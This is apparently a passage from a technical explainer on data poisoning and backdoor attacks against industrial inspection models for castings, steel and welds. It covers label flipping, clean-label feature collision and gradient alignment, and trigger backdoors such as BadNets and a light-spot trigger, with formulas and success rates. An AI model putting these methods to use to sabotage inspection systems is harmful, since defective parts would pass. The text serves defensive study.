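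Their main image test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 25,000 images for training. Adding one mislabelled picture for each genuine one in a group makes half the group's labels wrong, and adding two makes two thirds wrong. The table compares their results with the error that the ideal classifier and a purely memorising one would make on clear-cut images. The measured figures are increases in the error rate, averaged over the five worst-affected groups.

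| Mislabelled images added per genuine one | Wrong labels in the group | Ideal classifier | Memorising classifier | Large pretrained network, fine-tuned | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0% | 33% | 29% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | tie | 50% | 62% | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 67% | 63% | 48% |

The real networks behave more like the memorising classifier. They make errors well before half the labels are wrong, and they never fail completely. The five worst-hit groups had about 180 images on average, so adding one image for each genuine one takes about 0.7% of the training set, close to the share in the castings example. In the large network, accuracy outside the attacked groups fell by only 1.3%.

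These are the worst five groups out of 100, so an attacker with a particular group in mind should expect a smaller effect. Groups defined by meaning were usually harder to attack than groups found by clustering images that the network represents similarly. In a test with photographs of faces, two mislabelled images per genuine one raised the error by an average of 19% in the worst five groups defined by age and race, compared with 34% in the worst five found by clustering. Hairline cracks are a group defined by meaning, but they also look alike, so they may fall somewhere between the two. An attacker who can relabel existing training images has an easier job than one who can only add new ones, because relabelling also removes a correct example. *Fragile Giants* (2024) studies this relabelling attack.

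#### Why no algorithm can rule the attack out

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning methods have no defence against such attacks. They assume that the data consist of k separate groups and that the learner's decision about each group depends only on the examples in that group. For any training set of n images, some attack that adds at most n/k images then lowers the probability that the learner returns the same model as before to below 1/2. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the data, fewer than 2αn added images are enough, with probability at least 1 − exp(−αn/2).

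The attacker can add as many wrongly labelled cracks as there are correctly labelled ones. The learner then has two equally large sets of cracks with opposite labels and no information about which set is genuine. For the castings, α is 0.01 and n is 10,000, so fewer than 200 extra images are almost certainly enough.

The proof assumes that a method makes decisions group by group in this way. Nearest-neighbour methods do, but there is only some experimental evidence that neural networks do, and no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy. The proof also covers only methods without human input. An inspector who looks at a cracked casting labelled "good" has information that the algorithm lacks, so label audits can succeed where the theorem rules out an automatic filter.

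Automatic filters can increase the damage. A filter called TRIM repeatedly discards the training images with the highest loss, on the assumption that these are mislabelled. After the attack on the castings, the ideal classifier gives cracks a confidence of 0.4 in "defective". The loss is therefore 0.92 for a correctly labelled crack and 0.51 for a mislabelled one, so TRIM discards the correctly labelled cracks first. In the face test, TRIM cut the damage in the worst-hit group from 48% to −2%, but in another group the damage rose from 24% to 26%. Another filter found every poisoned image, but it removed 25.7% of the training set in all, including so much clean data that the attacked group gained little.

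### Evidence from inspection images

The most direct evidence for metal surfaces comes from *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing*, a study by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and the Finnish research centre VTT. The researchers trained a popular object detector on an industrial set of steel images. An object detector draws a box around each defect and names its type, so an attacker can tamper with either part of the label. The attacks aimed to make the model misjudge how serious a defect is, misjudge its size, or miss it altogether.

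Wrong labels did serious harm with less than 12% of the training data compromised. At that level, the study highlights errors in judging the size and seriousness of defects, not missed defects. In a plant that tolerates small flaws, these errors could matter as much as a miss, since a large crack measured as a small one also passes. The 12% figure is hard to apply to other datasets. In the castings set it would mean 1,200 images, more than twice the number of defective castings, while the 60 flipped labels that hide hairline cracks are only 0.6% of the set. The share of wrong labels within the affected defect type is a better guide.

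The researchers also altered images instead of labels, and this had little effect even when they poisoned more than half of the images in a class. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* therefore gives a factory good reason to protect its labels first. The result applies only to the alterations and the detector that the researchers tried, so it does not show that altered images are harmless. Stronger attacks calculate each change from its expected effect on training.

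Other results on such calculated images are mixed. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) used a network to generate poison images of handwritten digits and found that they did more damage than label flipping. In the face test by Jagielski and colleagues, optimising the mislabelled images raised the damage from 8% to 39% when the victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. The calculation averaged 5.4 hours per attack. When the victim trained the whole network, this method was too slow to run, and a faster one did less damage than plain label flipping (18% against 24%). A factory that retrains only the last layer to save time may therefore be more exposed to calculated images than the steel result suggests. Other attacks alter images but keep their correct labels, and these work on a different principle.

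#### Factories that train together

In federated learning, where several plants train a shared model without exchanging images, dishonest plants can mislabel their own images, but the honest plants still train on correctly labeled ones. In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) try to overcome this by training a network, called a generator, to produce images that look like one class, such as a particular steel defect, but carry the label of another. The dishonest plants then train only on these images.

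The experiments covered steel surfaces, power-line equipment and material textures. There were 20 participants, and 40% of those in each training round were malicious. On average, the final model assigned the attacker's chosen label to 83.97% of the test images in the attacked class, between 15.57 and 30.8 points more than with three earlier attacks. (The abstract wrongly gives 83.97% as the size of the improvement.) Accuracy on the main task fell by just under 8.9 points, to 85.13%, while the earlier attacks reduced it by more than 20 points.

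Much of this loss may come from the attacked class. In the steel data, each of the six defect types makes up a sixth of the images, so getting 84% of one type wrong lowers overall accuracy by up to 14 points. Hairline cracks make up only 1% of the castings test set, so the same success rate would lower accuracy by 0.84 points. An attack on a rare defect is therefore easier to miss than these figures imply.

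The assumption that four in ten partners are dishonest is harder to accept, and the attack weakened as the share of malicious participants fell. When Liu and colleagues trained the generator for too long, its pictures became almost identical to real ones, so the attack turned into plain label flipping and its success rate dropped. They attribute the drop to the conflict with correct labels from the honest plants. This conflict does not arise when one labeller controls every label of a defect type.

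### Defects among the good images

Anomaly detectors train only on images of good parts, so the equivalent of flipping a label is adding an image of a defective casting to the training set. The set has no images labelled "defective" to counteract its effect.

PatchCore, a widely used detector, illustrates how little this can take. A pretrained network divides each good image into patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. PatchCore stores a selection of these descriptions in a memory bank M. For a new image x, it finds the distance from each patch p to the most similar stored patch m. The largest of these distances is the image's anomaly score:

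s(x) = max over p in x of ( min over m in M of ‖p − m‖ )

Suppose the threshold is 5 and a patch with a hairline crack is at a distance of 8 from the nearest good patch. PatchCore rejects the casting. If someone has filed a similar crack among the good images, the memory bank may contain a patch at a distance of 2. The cracked patch's score then falls from 8 to 2, and the casting passes unless another of its patches scores above 5. Adding entries to the memory bank can shorten the distance to the nearest one but never lengthen it, so misfiled defects can cause missed defects but not false rejects, as long as the threshold and the other entries stay the same.

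If one crack in 100 is mislabelled, a classifier's ideal confidence in "defective" only drops to 0.99. PatchCore doesn't average over labels in this way, so a single stored crack can make it pass every crack that is similar enough. Its selection method adds to the problem. To cover as much variety as possible with few entries, PatchCore fills its memory bank with patches that differ from those already chosen, and a crack among 9,500 good castings is about as different as a patch can be. *TailedCore* (2025) reports measurements that show this bias towards anomalies.

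#### Measured effects

*SoftPatch* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested PatchCore on MVTec AD, a public set of images of 15 products and materials, after adding defective images to the good ones at a rate of 10%. The paper measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

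| Defective images filed among the good ones | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
| Other defects than those in the test | 0.984 |
| Rotated copies of defects in the test | 0.950 |
| Warped copies | 0.933 |
| Copies with added noise and blur | 0.848 |
| Copies with added noise | 0.760 |
| Exactly the same images as in the test | 0.683 |

The danger in a factory is lower than the last row suggests, because a factory never inspects the same photograph twice. It is probably higher than the second row suggests. As the researchers point out, the defects in MVTec AD differ greatly from one another, so a stored defect rarely resembles a new one. Hairline cracks in castings of one design, photographed under the same lamp, should resemble each other more, so the rows for rotated and warped copies may be the closest comparison. Even there, an average over all defects would hide much of the damage if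 the detector missed only hairline cracks.

The 10% rate is also far above what a saboteur at the castings plant could achieve. Filing all 100 images of hairline cracks among the 9,500 good images gives a rate of about 1%. For a memory bank, however, the rate matters less than how closely new defects resemble the stored ones.

Choosing between PatchCore and PaDiM, another detector, is not a reliable protection, because published results conflict. PaDiM summarises the good patches at each position by their average and spread, and one crack among thousands barely changes an average. Jiang and colleagues found that it lost less than PatchCore when the same defects appeared in training and test, and *SoftPatch+* (2024) reports the same advantage for detectors of this kind. In *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026), however, PaDiM scored lower than PatchCore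 at 10% contamination in six of the seven product categories compared here, and its score fell more between 10% and 20%. For cables it fell from 0.651 to 0.344, which is worse than guessing, while PatchCore fell from 0.880 to 0.737.

Evidence from outside image inspection supports the concern about memory banks. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, mixed recorded attacks into the normal sensor data of a water-treatment plant, at rates from 1% to 10%, and compared 11 detectors. Detectors that rely on distances to stored examples or on local density degraded most. A detector's score on clean data did not predict how well it would handle the contamination.

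#### Filtering the patches, and setting the threshold

Jiang and colleagues propose a filter that removes the 15% of patches that look most out of place before the memory bank is built. With this filter, AUROC was 0.982 even when the same defective images appeared in both the training and test sets. The filter relies on defects being rare and isolated. If sixty training images showed similar cracks at the same corner of a casting, the cracks would form their own cluster and might no longer look out of place. *TailedCore* reports that the filter also discards most patches from product types with only a few training images, so the inspection model could reject a rare but sound variant.

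A misfiled defect can also do harm by raising the detection threshold, even if it never enters the memory bank. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold just above the highest score in a separate group of castings labelled good. If one of those castings has a hairline crack, the threshold will be above its score, and the detector will pass many castings with similar cracks. The studies on water-plant data avoided this problem by setting thresholds on correctly labelled data, but Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that doing so may be optimistic.

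### Sabotage and ordinary mistakes

Wrong labels also occur without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues found small scratches in many of the supposedly good training images for one product in BTAD, a public set of factory images, and a few misfiled defects in MVTec AD. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* counts only deliberate changes as poisoning, not accidental label flips. The same wrong label has the same effect on training whether it was deliberate or accidental, so any difference in the damage must come from which labels are wrong.

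Mistakes that go equally in both directions do surprisingly little. If a share r of all labels is wrong, whatever the casting looks like, the learned probability becomes

p̃(x) = (1 − r) · p(x) + r · (1 − p(x)) = r + (1 − 2r) · p(x)

For any r below 1/2, this probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when p(x) does, so an ideal classifier with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. A saboteur flips labels in one direction and concentrates the flips on one defect type, so no opposite flips offset them.

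But honest mistakes are rarely spread so evenly. Tired labellers overlook hairline cracks far more often than missing corners, and they mark cracked castings as good more often than they mark good castings as cracked. Overlooking 60 of the 100 hairline cracks by accident does about as much damage as relabelling 60 on purpose. A factory that finds such a pattern should correct the labels and retrain the model, whatever the cause.

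The pictures may still show whether the wrong labels are mistakes or sabotage. Honest mistakes should occur mostly on the faintest cracks, whereas a saboteur who picks cracks at random will also mislabel wide, well-lit ones that no trained inspector would overlook. A careful saboteur could mislabel only the faint cracks and blame the lighting. The model would then probably still reject castings with obvious cracks, because those cracks would keep their correct labels.

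## Poisoning with correctly labelled images

A label audit can catch flipped labels but not a clean-label attack, in which the labels are correct and the attacker changes only pixels, by amounts that are hard to see. Most such attacks target one image x\*, such as a photograph of a particular cracked casting, which the attacker does not alter. The attacker instead alters a few photographs of good castings in the training set to try to make the trained model classify x\* as good.

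This can work because two images that look quite different to a person can have almost the same features. An image's features are the list of numbers φ(x) that all the layers before the last one compute from the image x. The last layer only draws a boundary between the features of good and defective castings, so it gives two images with almost the same features nearly the same output.

### Feature collision

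Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, turned this weakness into an attack. The attacker takes an ordinary image b from the class that x\* should end up in, here a good casting, and searches for a poison p:

p = argmin over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x\*)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the features of p towards those of x\*. The second penalises p for looking different from b, and β sets the balance between them. The search starts at b and alternates between a small pixel change that brings the features closer to those of x\* and a small step back towards b. The result still looks like a good casting, so the labeller correctly marks it "good".

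Suppose the network had only two features, u and v, and that without the poison its last layer would reject every casting with u > 0. Training on p tilts this boundary:

| Image | Features (u, v) | Training label | Answer without the poison (reject if u > 0) | Answer with the poison (reject if u > 0.4v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical good casting | (−2, 0) | good | good | good |
| Typical defective casting | (2, 0) | defective | defective | defective |
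| Poison p | (0.9, 2.9) | good | defective | good |
| Chosen casting x\* | (1, 3) | not in the training set | defective | good |

The old boundary puts p on the wrong side for its label, so training rotates the boundary by about 22 degrees until the model classifies p as good. The chosen casting, x\*, lies right next to p, so the model now classifies it as good too. Since x\* is not in the training set, training has no label for it that would counteract this change.

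In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photographs. They trained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each and one poison image. They repeated this for 1,099 chosen images, and the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, and the decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees.

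The researchers warn that a perfect score is not typical. Their last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned ones. A layer of that size might not fit all 10,000 castings images, but it would easily fit the five to ten images used in an on-site update.

When training changes all the layers, a single poison fails because the early layers adapt until p has the features of a good casting again, while x\* stays where it was in feature space. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by using about 50 poisons made from different base images, each with a faint copy of x\* laid over it at 30% opacity. With a small network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the model then classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The overlay would work poorly for castings because a hairline crack at 30% opacity still looks like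 a faint hairline crack, and a careful labeller might well label that casting defective.

### Surrounding the chosen image

Feature collision also depends on knowing φ. In a network that the attacker has not seen, p and x\* may have quite different features. The Convex Polytope attack, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), therefore surrounds x\* with several poisons in feature space. If a straight boundary puts all the poisons on the "good" side, x\* is on that side too because it lies between them.

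*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) put x\* at the centre of the group by making the average of the poisons' features match the features of x\*. This cut the calculation from about 17 hours to under one. With a shortened version of the calculation, five poisons among 500 fine-tuning images succeeded 42.5% of the time, and ten succeeded 57.75%. The success rate fell to between 20% and 25% when the attacker prepared the poisons on networks that shared no training images with the victim's network.

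### Gradient alignment

These attacks work best when φ hardly changes during training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, wanted one that would also work on a network trained from random weights. If the attacker could add x\* to the training set with the label "good", its gradient g\* would push the model towards passing it, but the label would be visibly wrong. So the attacker alters a set of good images until their combined gradient g_P, calculated with their own correct labels, points the same way. The quantity to minimise is

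B = 1 − (g\* · g_P) / (‖g\*‖ ‖g_P‖)

B is 0 when the two gradients have the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Take a model with two weights and g\* = (3, 4). If the unaltered good castings have a combined gradient of (4, −3), B is 1, and a small training step on them leaves the loss for "x\* is good" almost unchanged. If the alterations change this gradient to (4, 2), B drops to about 0.11. A training step of size η then lowers that loss by roughly (3 × 4 + 4 × 2)η = 20η, even though x\* is not in the training data.

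The attacker calculates the alignment using one trained network, while the victim's network starts from different weights that change throughout training. The effect still carried over, and the alignment stayed positive to the end of the poisoned training run that Geiping and colleagues measured.

The attack altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set (500 images), changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. It succeeded in 90% of trials on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, compared with 1.25% for the feature-collision objective. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the training images by at most 8 levels worked 80% of the time, though this was tested on only about ten chosen images. With changes of up to 32 levels, the attack also succeeded in one of five runs on Google's Cloud AutoML, a training service whose network the attacker did not know.

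Training programs usually shift, crop and mirror images at random, which disrupts such finely tuned changes. These random edits cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose back to 91.25% when the attacker included the same edits in the calculation.

### How sensitive the results are

The benchmark study *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* repeated the early attacks in their original set-ups and then changed one condition at a time.

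| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 88% |
| Pixel changes limited to 8 of 255 levels | 7% | 80% |
| Network pretrained on a separate set of images | 16% | 100% |
| Victim uses a different network from the attacker's | 4% | 16% |
| Chosen image mirrored after the attack | 7% | 40% |

In tests that applied the same rules to every attack, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew the victim's frozen network and in 8.5% when the victim used a different one. These trials used 25 poisoned images among 2,500 fine-tuning images. For CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, gradient alignment had an average success rate of 26% across three network types, and none of the other attacks reached 3%.

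The poisoning rate was also a poor guide to an attack's success. With 1% of the training set poisoned throughout, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% on 500 training images to 26% on 50,000, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%. A poisoning rate from one of these papers therefore can't predict what the same rate would do to a training set of 10,000 castings.

The stronger attacks succeeded more often in newer tests. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and measured success rates of 95% to 100% for Bullseye Polytope, 75% to 100% for gradient alignment and 15% to 35% for feature collision. In the Bullseye Polytope and feature-collision tests, the attacker knew the pretrained network. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded only 30% of the time against a network trained from scratch.

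Success also varies widely between images, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. Their 900 gradient-alignment attacks on pictures of planes succeeded 79% of the time on average, but about 59% of the attacks worked in every trial and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of trials. The success rate was 47% for planes that clean networks classified correctly throughout training and 94% for planes they kept getting wrong. This pattern did not hold on Tiny ImageNet. If it holds for castings, a wide crack that every model rejects would be hard to target, while faint cracks that the model might have passed anyway would be easy.

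Both recent studies used ResNet-18 and VGG networks, so their figures may not apply to larger pretrained models. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) considers targeted poisoning of CLIP, a model that learns from captioned pictures. The attacker supplies false captions, so this is a wrong-label attack.

Poisoned images with correct labels can also lower a model's accuracy across all images. Geiping and colleagues mention a benign use, in which people alter their own photographs so that nobody can usefully train a model on them. Sabotage of this kind is easier to catch than an attack on one image, because an ordinary test on clean images shows the drop in accuracy.

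### One casting, photographed afresh

Geiping and colleagues illustrate their attack with a luggage scanner that learns to pass one particular suitcase. This resembles factory inspection, but in their experiments the attacker has the exact image that the model will later see. An attacker could not have that image on a castings line, because position, light and sensor noise differ a little in every new photograph. The figures for mirrored images suggest that the attack may fail on a slightly different image.

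However, mirroring is a much bigger change than a casting undergoes in a fixture under a fixed camera. An attacker who has the casting beforehand can also photograph it many times. Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether using several views helps, with pictures of 14 cars on a turntable. Poisons calculated from five views of a car worked on 49.56% of the views the attacker had not used, over 16 percentage points more than poisons calculated from one view. The attack needed only five poisons, but the victim's pretrained network was frozen. The attack could be easier or harder with castings, because a car fills the picture, whereas a hairline crack may be a few pixels wide and look different when the angle of the lamp changes.

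The effort makes little sense for a $20 casting, but it might for a single large turbine housing, or where the model classifies stored images. Suppose the car maker keeps each casting's photograph under its serial number and, after a dispute with the foundry, runs the retrained model on the old photographs of rejected parts. The attacker can then know every pixel of x\*. This is the inspection case closest to the published experiments, especially if the factory fine-tunes only the last layer of a pretrained network that anyone can download.

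Hiding a whole defect type this way looks much harder. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training set and raised the number of chosen images from one to four, success per image fell from 90% to 36%. With 16 chosen images, it was 18%, even when they poisoned 4% of the set. Their chosen images had little in common, so the attack might work better on cracks that look alike, but the weak effect of altered images in the steel-inspection study suggests it might not.

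The anomaly detector PatchCore could be more exposed than a classifier, because it takes its features from a frozen pretrained network. An altered picture of a good casting could add a patch with a crack's features to the memory bank, which would have much the same effect as a misfiled picture of a crack. This is an inference from how the two methods work, as the experiments described here attacked only classifiers.

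The attacker also has to get the altered files into the training set. Anyone who can edit both images and labels has little reason to use a clean-label attack, since flipping labels is simpler and hides a whole defect type. A clean-label attack suits someone who delivers image files for others to label, such as an employee of the integrator, or someone who expects an audit. An audit may miss most of the poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had altered pixels and correct labels.

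A foundry that sends sample castings instead of image files would find this attack harder because it doesn't control the pixels. A change of 8 brightness levels, tuned pixel by pixel, is unlikely to survive being reproduced on metal and photographed. The foundry would need a mark that the camera can see, which makes a backdoor the more likely attack.

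## Backdoors learned from marked training images

A blue dot on a casting can make an inspection model answer "good" only if training has linked the dot to that answer. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the basic way to create such a link. The attacker adds a mark to some training images, labels them with the target class and trains the network as usual.

For an image x, the marked image is

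T(x) = (1 − m)x + m d

The pattern d holds the mark's colours, and the mask m determines where the mark goes. For a solid blue dot, m is 1 inside a small circle and 0 everywhere else, so the pixels in the circle turn blue and the rest of the image stays the same.

Gu and colleagues first tested this on small grey images of handwritten digits, with a network that was 99.5% accurate. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the ordinary images. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the pixel, changed the labels and added the copies to the training set. For each of the 90 pairs of digits, the network gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 99.91% of marked images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the network classified each marked digit as the next one up, so a marked 3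 became a 4. Marking 10% of the training images was enough for the attack to work.

Their second test used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs and three triggers the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. Depending on the trigger, the model classified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% with one. The change was larger in the target class, where accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% with the bomb as trigger. A user who measured accuracy for each class could have noticed this drop, but not its cause.

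In *BadNets* (2017), the attacker is the company that trains the network for a client. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the number of images per batch before the training worked. An attacker who only supplies images cannot change these settings, but Chen, Liu and colleagues showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) that such an attacker can also succeed.

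### Why ordinary training learns the mark

Suppose an attacker copies 100 images of defective castings, pastes a blue dot on each copy and labels the copies "good". The training set now contains 100 pairs of images that differ only in the dot but have opposite labels. A network that ignores the dot must get one image in each pair wrong, so a network can fit both only by responding to the dot.

A simplified model shows how strong this pressure is. Let the network's confidence in "good" be 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with

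z = a + b·u

Here a is the evidence from the casting itself, u is 1 if the image has a dot and 0 if not, and b is the weight that training gives to the dot. Suppose a is 4 for a clearly good casting and −4 for a clearly defective one, and b starts at 0. The gradient of the loss then pushes b upwards with the following strength:

| Training image | Label | Confidence in that label | Push on b |
|---|---|---|---|
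| Good casting, no dot | good | 0.98 | 0 |
| Defective casting, no dot | defective | 0.98 | 0 |
| Defective casting with a dot | good | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Good casting with a dot | good | 0.98 | 0.02 |

All 100 marked copies increase b during training, and no other image affects b because no other image has a dot. Once b reaches 8, a casting with a clear crack and a dot has z = −4 + 8 = 4, so the model is 98% confident that it is good. For castings without a dot, u is 0 and b has no effect, so clean accuracy stays the same.

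In a real network, the response to the dot shares weights with other features, so a backdoor can somewhat reduce accuracy on clean images, as it did with the speed-limit signs. In some networks, though, the response to the trigger is largely separate from other features. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that responded only to the mark. The traffic-sign networks had no such first-layer filters, but groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when the trigger was present.

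The attack is harder if the mark already appears on castings from the production line. If the training set contains the 100 copies labeled "good" and 25 correctly labeled images of defective castings with a dot, an ideal classifier learns that a dotted defective casting is "good" with probability 0.8. The castings program would still pass it at a rejection threshold of 0.5 but reject it at 0.1. Images of defective castings with the plant's usual chalk marks, stickers and paint are therefore useful for training, as long as their labels are right.

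### Triggers are features too

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger cannot in principle be distinguished from a natural feature by looking at the data alone. To a classifier, a blue dot and cat ears are both features that some images have and that help predict the label. An attacker can also choose a trigger that already appears in ordinary images. The researchers pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats without changing the labels, and adding a hat to other pictures then moved the model's answers towards "cat". The same training set could have arisen without an attack if the cats people photographed happened to wear hats. Any method that detects backdoors must therefore assume something about the images or the attack.

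Khaddaj and colleagues propose the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define g(k) as the model's average output on images with a certain feature when the training set contains k such images. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more image:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful trigger is strong because a few marked training images change the model's answers a lot. The researchers note that accuracy on a rare dog breed also improves quickly with each new training image, so by this measure a rare type of defect could look like a trigger.

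The argument is convincing for photographs from the internet, where nobody can list everything that belongs in a picture of a cat, but it is weaker for images of castings. An engineer knows that a blue dot doesn't affect whether the metal is sound, and the images and labels don't contain that information. This knowledge helps less with a tool mark or a patch of rust, which could be related to quality.

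### Fainter marks

Chen and colleagues made the mark harder to notice by blending a pattern k into the whole image:

T(x) = (1 − α)x + αk

This is the patch formula with the mask set to α everywhere. With α = 0.2, an image pixel of brightness 120 blended with a pattern pixel of brightness 250 becomes 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 250 = 146.

"Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning" describes attacks on a face recognition system, using about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The attacker knew neither the network nor the other training images. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 115 poisoned images when the trigger was a pattern blended over the whole picture, and more than 90% of the time with 57 when it was a pair of purple sunglasses. The sunglasses could be faint in the training images (α = 0.2) and fully visible when the attacker used them, so a person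 checking the training set would have seen little sign of them.

The 57 images are only about 0.01% of the collection, but they were all labeled with one person's name. The collection averages about 470 images per person, so they would make up roughly a tenth of the target class. In the castings set, 57 images would be 0.6% of the class "good", so they may not have the same effect.

### Marks on correctly labelled images

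In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker marks only images that already belong to the target class, such as good castings. This takes more images than an attack with mislabelled ones because the model is already 98% confident that these castings are good. Each marked image therefore pushes b with a strength of only 0.02, about 1/55 as strongly as a mislabelled one (see the table of pushes).

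Attackers therefore make the marked images harder to classify by their ordinary features. If they alter a good casting's picture until a drops from 4 to 0, the push rises from 0.02 to 0.5. Abbasi and colleagues describe one method that does this with adversarial changes or a generative model. If a foundry sends marked sample castings, the model would learn little from dots on clearly sound ones and more from dots on borderline castings that the car maker accepts as good.

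*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attacks under the same protocol. The table shows the attack success rates of four of them on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set.

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10, 0.3% poisoned | CIFAR-10, 5% poisoned | Imagenette, 0.3% poisoned | Imagenette, 5% poisoned |
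|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | wrong | 100% | 100% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | wrong | 94.8% | 99.8% | 73.5% | 98.9% |
| Narcissus | correct | 98.9% | 100% | 13.6% | 86.1% |
| Grond | correct | 76.6% | 92.9% | 1.8% | 60.2% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points in these tests. Imagenette is the better comparison for the castings because it has about 9,500 training images. At 0.3%, the attacker controls 150 images in CIFAR-10 but fewer than 30 in Imagenette, which may explain part of the difference. A simple patch with wrong labels still worked most of the time with so few images, while the clean-label attacks mostly failed. In a set with ten equal classes, a clean-label attack at 5% has to mark half the target class.

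### Triggers that differ from image to image

A fixed mark has a weakness, which is that anyone who finds it in one image can look for it in the others. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that train a second network to design a new trigger for each image:

T(x) = (1 − m(x))x + m(x)d(x)

The mask and the pattern now depend on the image x, and a trigger copied from one image does not work on another. This defeats many tools that search for a single shared pattern.

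The WaNet attack slightly warps each image. The warp is always the same, but its effect on each pixel depends on the neighbouring pixels, so there is no fixed pattern to cut out. With 0.3% of the training images poisoned, Tajalli and colleagues measured a success rate of 61.0% on Imagenette, and clean accuracy fell from 87.7% to 79.1%. Other attacks alter an image's low frequencies, which are its broad, gradual changes in brightness, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a summary of a US government research programme.

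The subtler triggers are less of a threat from people who only handle parts, because no one can warp a casting by a fraction of a pixel at every point. The attacker would need access to the image files or to the software between the camera and the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, try to overcome this limit by using visible objects that fit each scene as triggers, so that an attacker can later use real objects of the same kind.

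Tajalli and colleagues compared attacks by measuring how much each one changes the image, the network's features and its weights. None was hard to notice in all three. WaNet barely changed the image but left clearer traces inside the network. The clean-label attacks left few traces in the weights but changed the image a lot.

### A light spot on a weld

The closest published case to an inspection line comes from laser welding. In the conference paper *An illumination based backdoor attack against crack detection systems* (27 May 2025), Huo, Schmies and colleagues trained a network to find cracks in video frames of a weld and made it miss them when a spot of light appeared in the picture. They welded thin sheets of stainless steel while a machine stretched them, which caused some welds to crack. A camera recorded the welding at 778 frames a second.

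The small network had five convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer that shrinks the image, and then two fully connected layers. It reached 99.26% accuracy without an attack. The attacker could change the training data but did not know the network or control its training.

The light spot is brightest at its centre (Cx, Cy) and fades to nothing at radius R. For a pixel (i, j):

D = √((i − Cx)² + (j − Cy)²)

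T = I × (1 − D/R)

x′ = min(255, x + T) if D < R, and x′ = x otherwise

I is the brightness of the spot, and 255 is the brightest value a pixel can have. With I = 170 and R = 19, the spot adds 170 levels at the centre and 85 halfway to the edge. The network's input is 64 by 128 pixels, so this spot covers about 14% of the picture.

Huo and colleagues tested the attack with wrong labels and with correct labels. Their training set had roughly 10,000 frames, with nearly 4,000 from each of two welds without cracks and about 200 from each of ten short sequences with cracks.

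| | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with the added light | One crack sequence, about 200 frames, relabelled "no crack" | One weld without cracks, about 4,000 frames |
| Share of all training frames | 2% | 40% |
| Share of the class they came from | 10% of crack frames | 50% of crack-free frames |
| Clean accuracy | 98.91% | 99.23% |
| Attack success rate | 94.29% | 94.86% |

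The paper gives the clean-label poisoning rate as 40% in one place and 50% in another. Judging by the frame counts, the first figure is probably a share of all frames and the second a share of the crack-free ones. Either way, the clean-label attack needed about 20 times as many frames for the same result. Adding light alone to crack-free frames did not work well. The researchers suspected that the network could already classify these frames by other features, so they then changed their contrast to make those features harder to learn. When they poisoned 70% of the crack-free frames, the attack succeeded every time, but clean accuracy fell to 92.23%.

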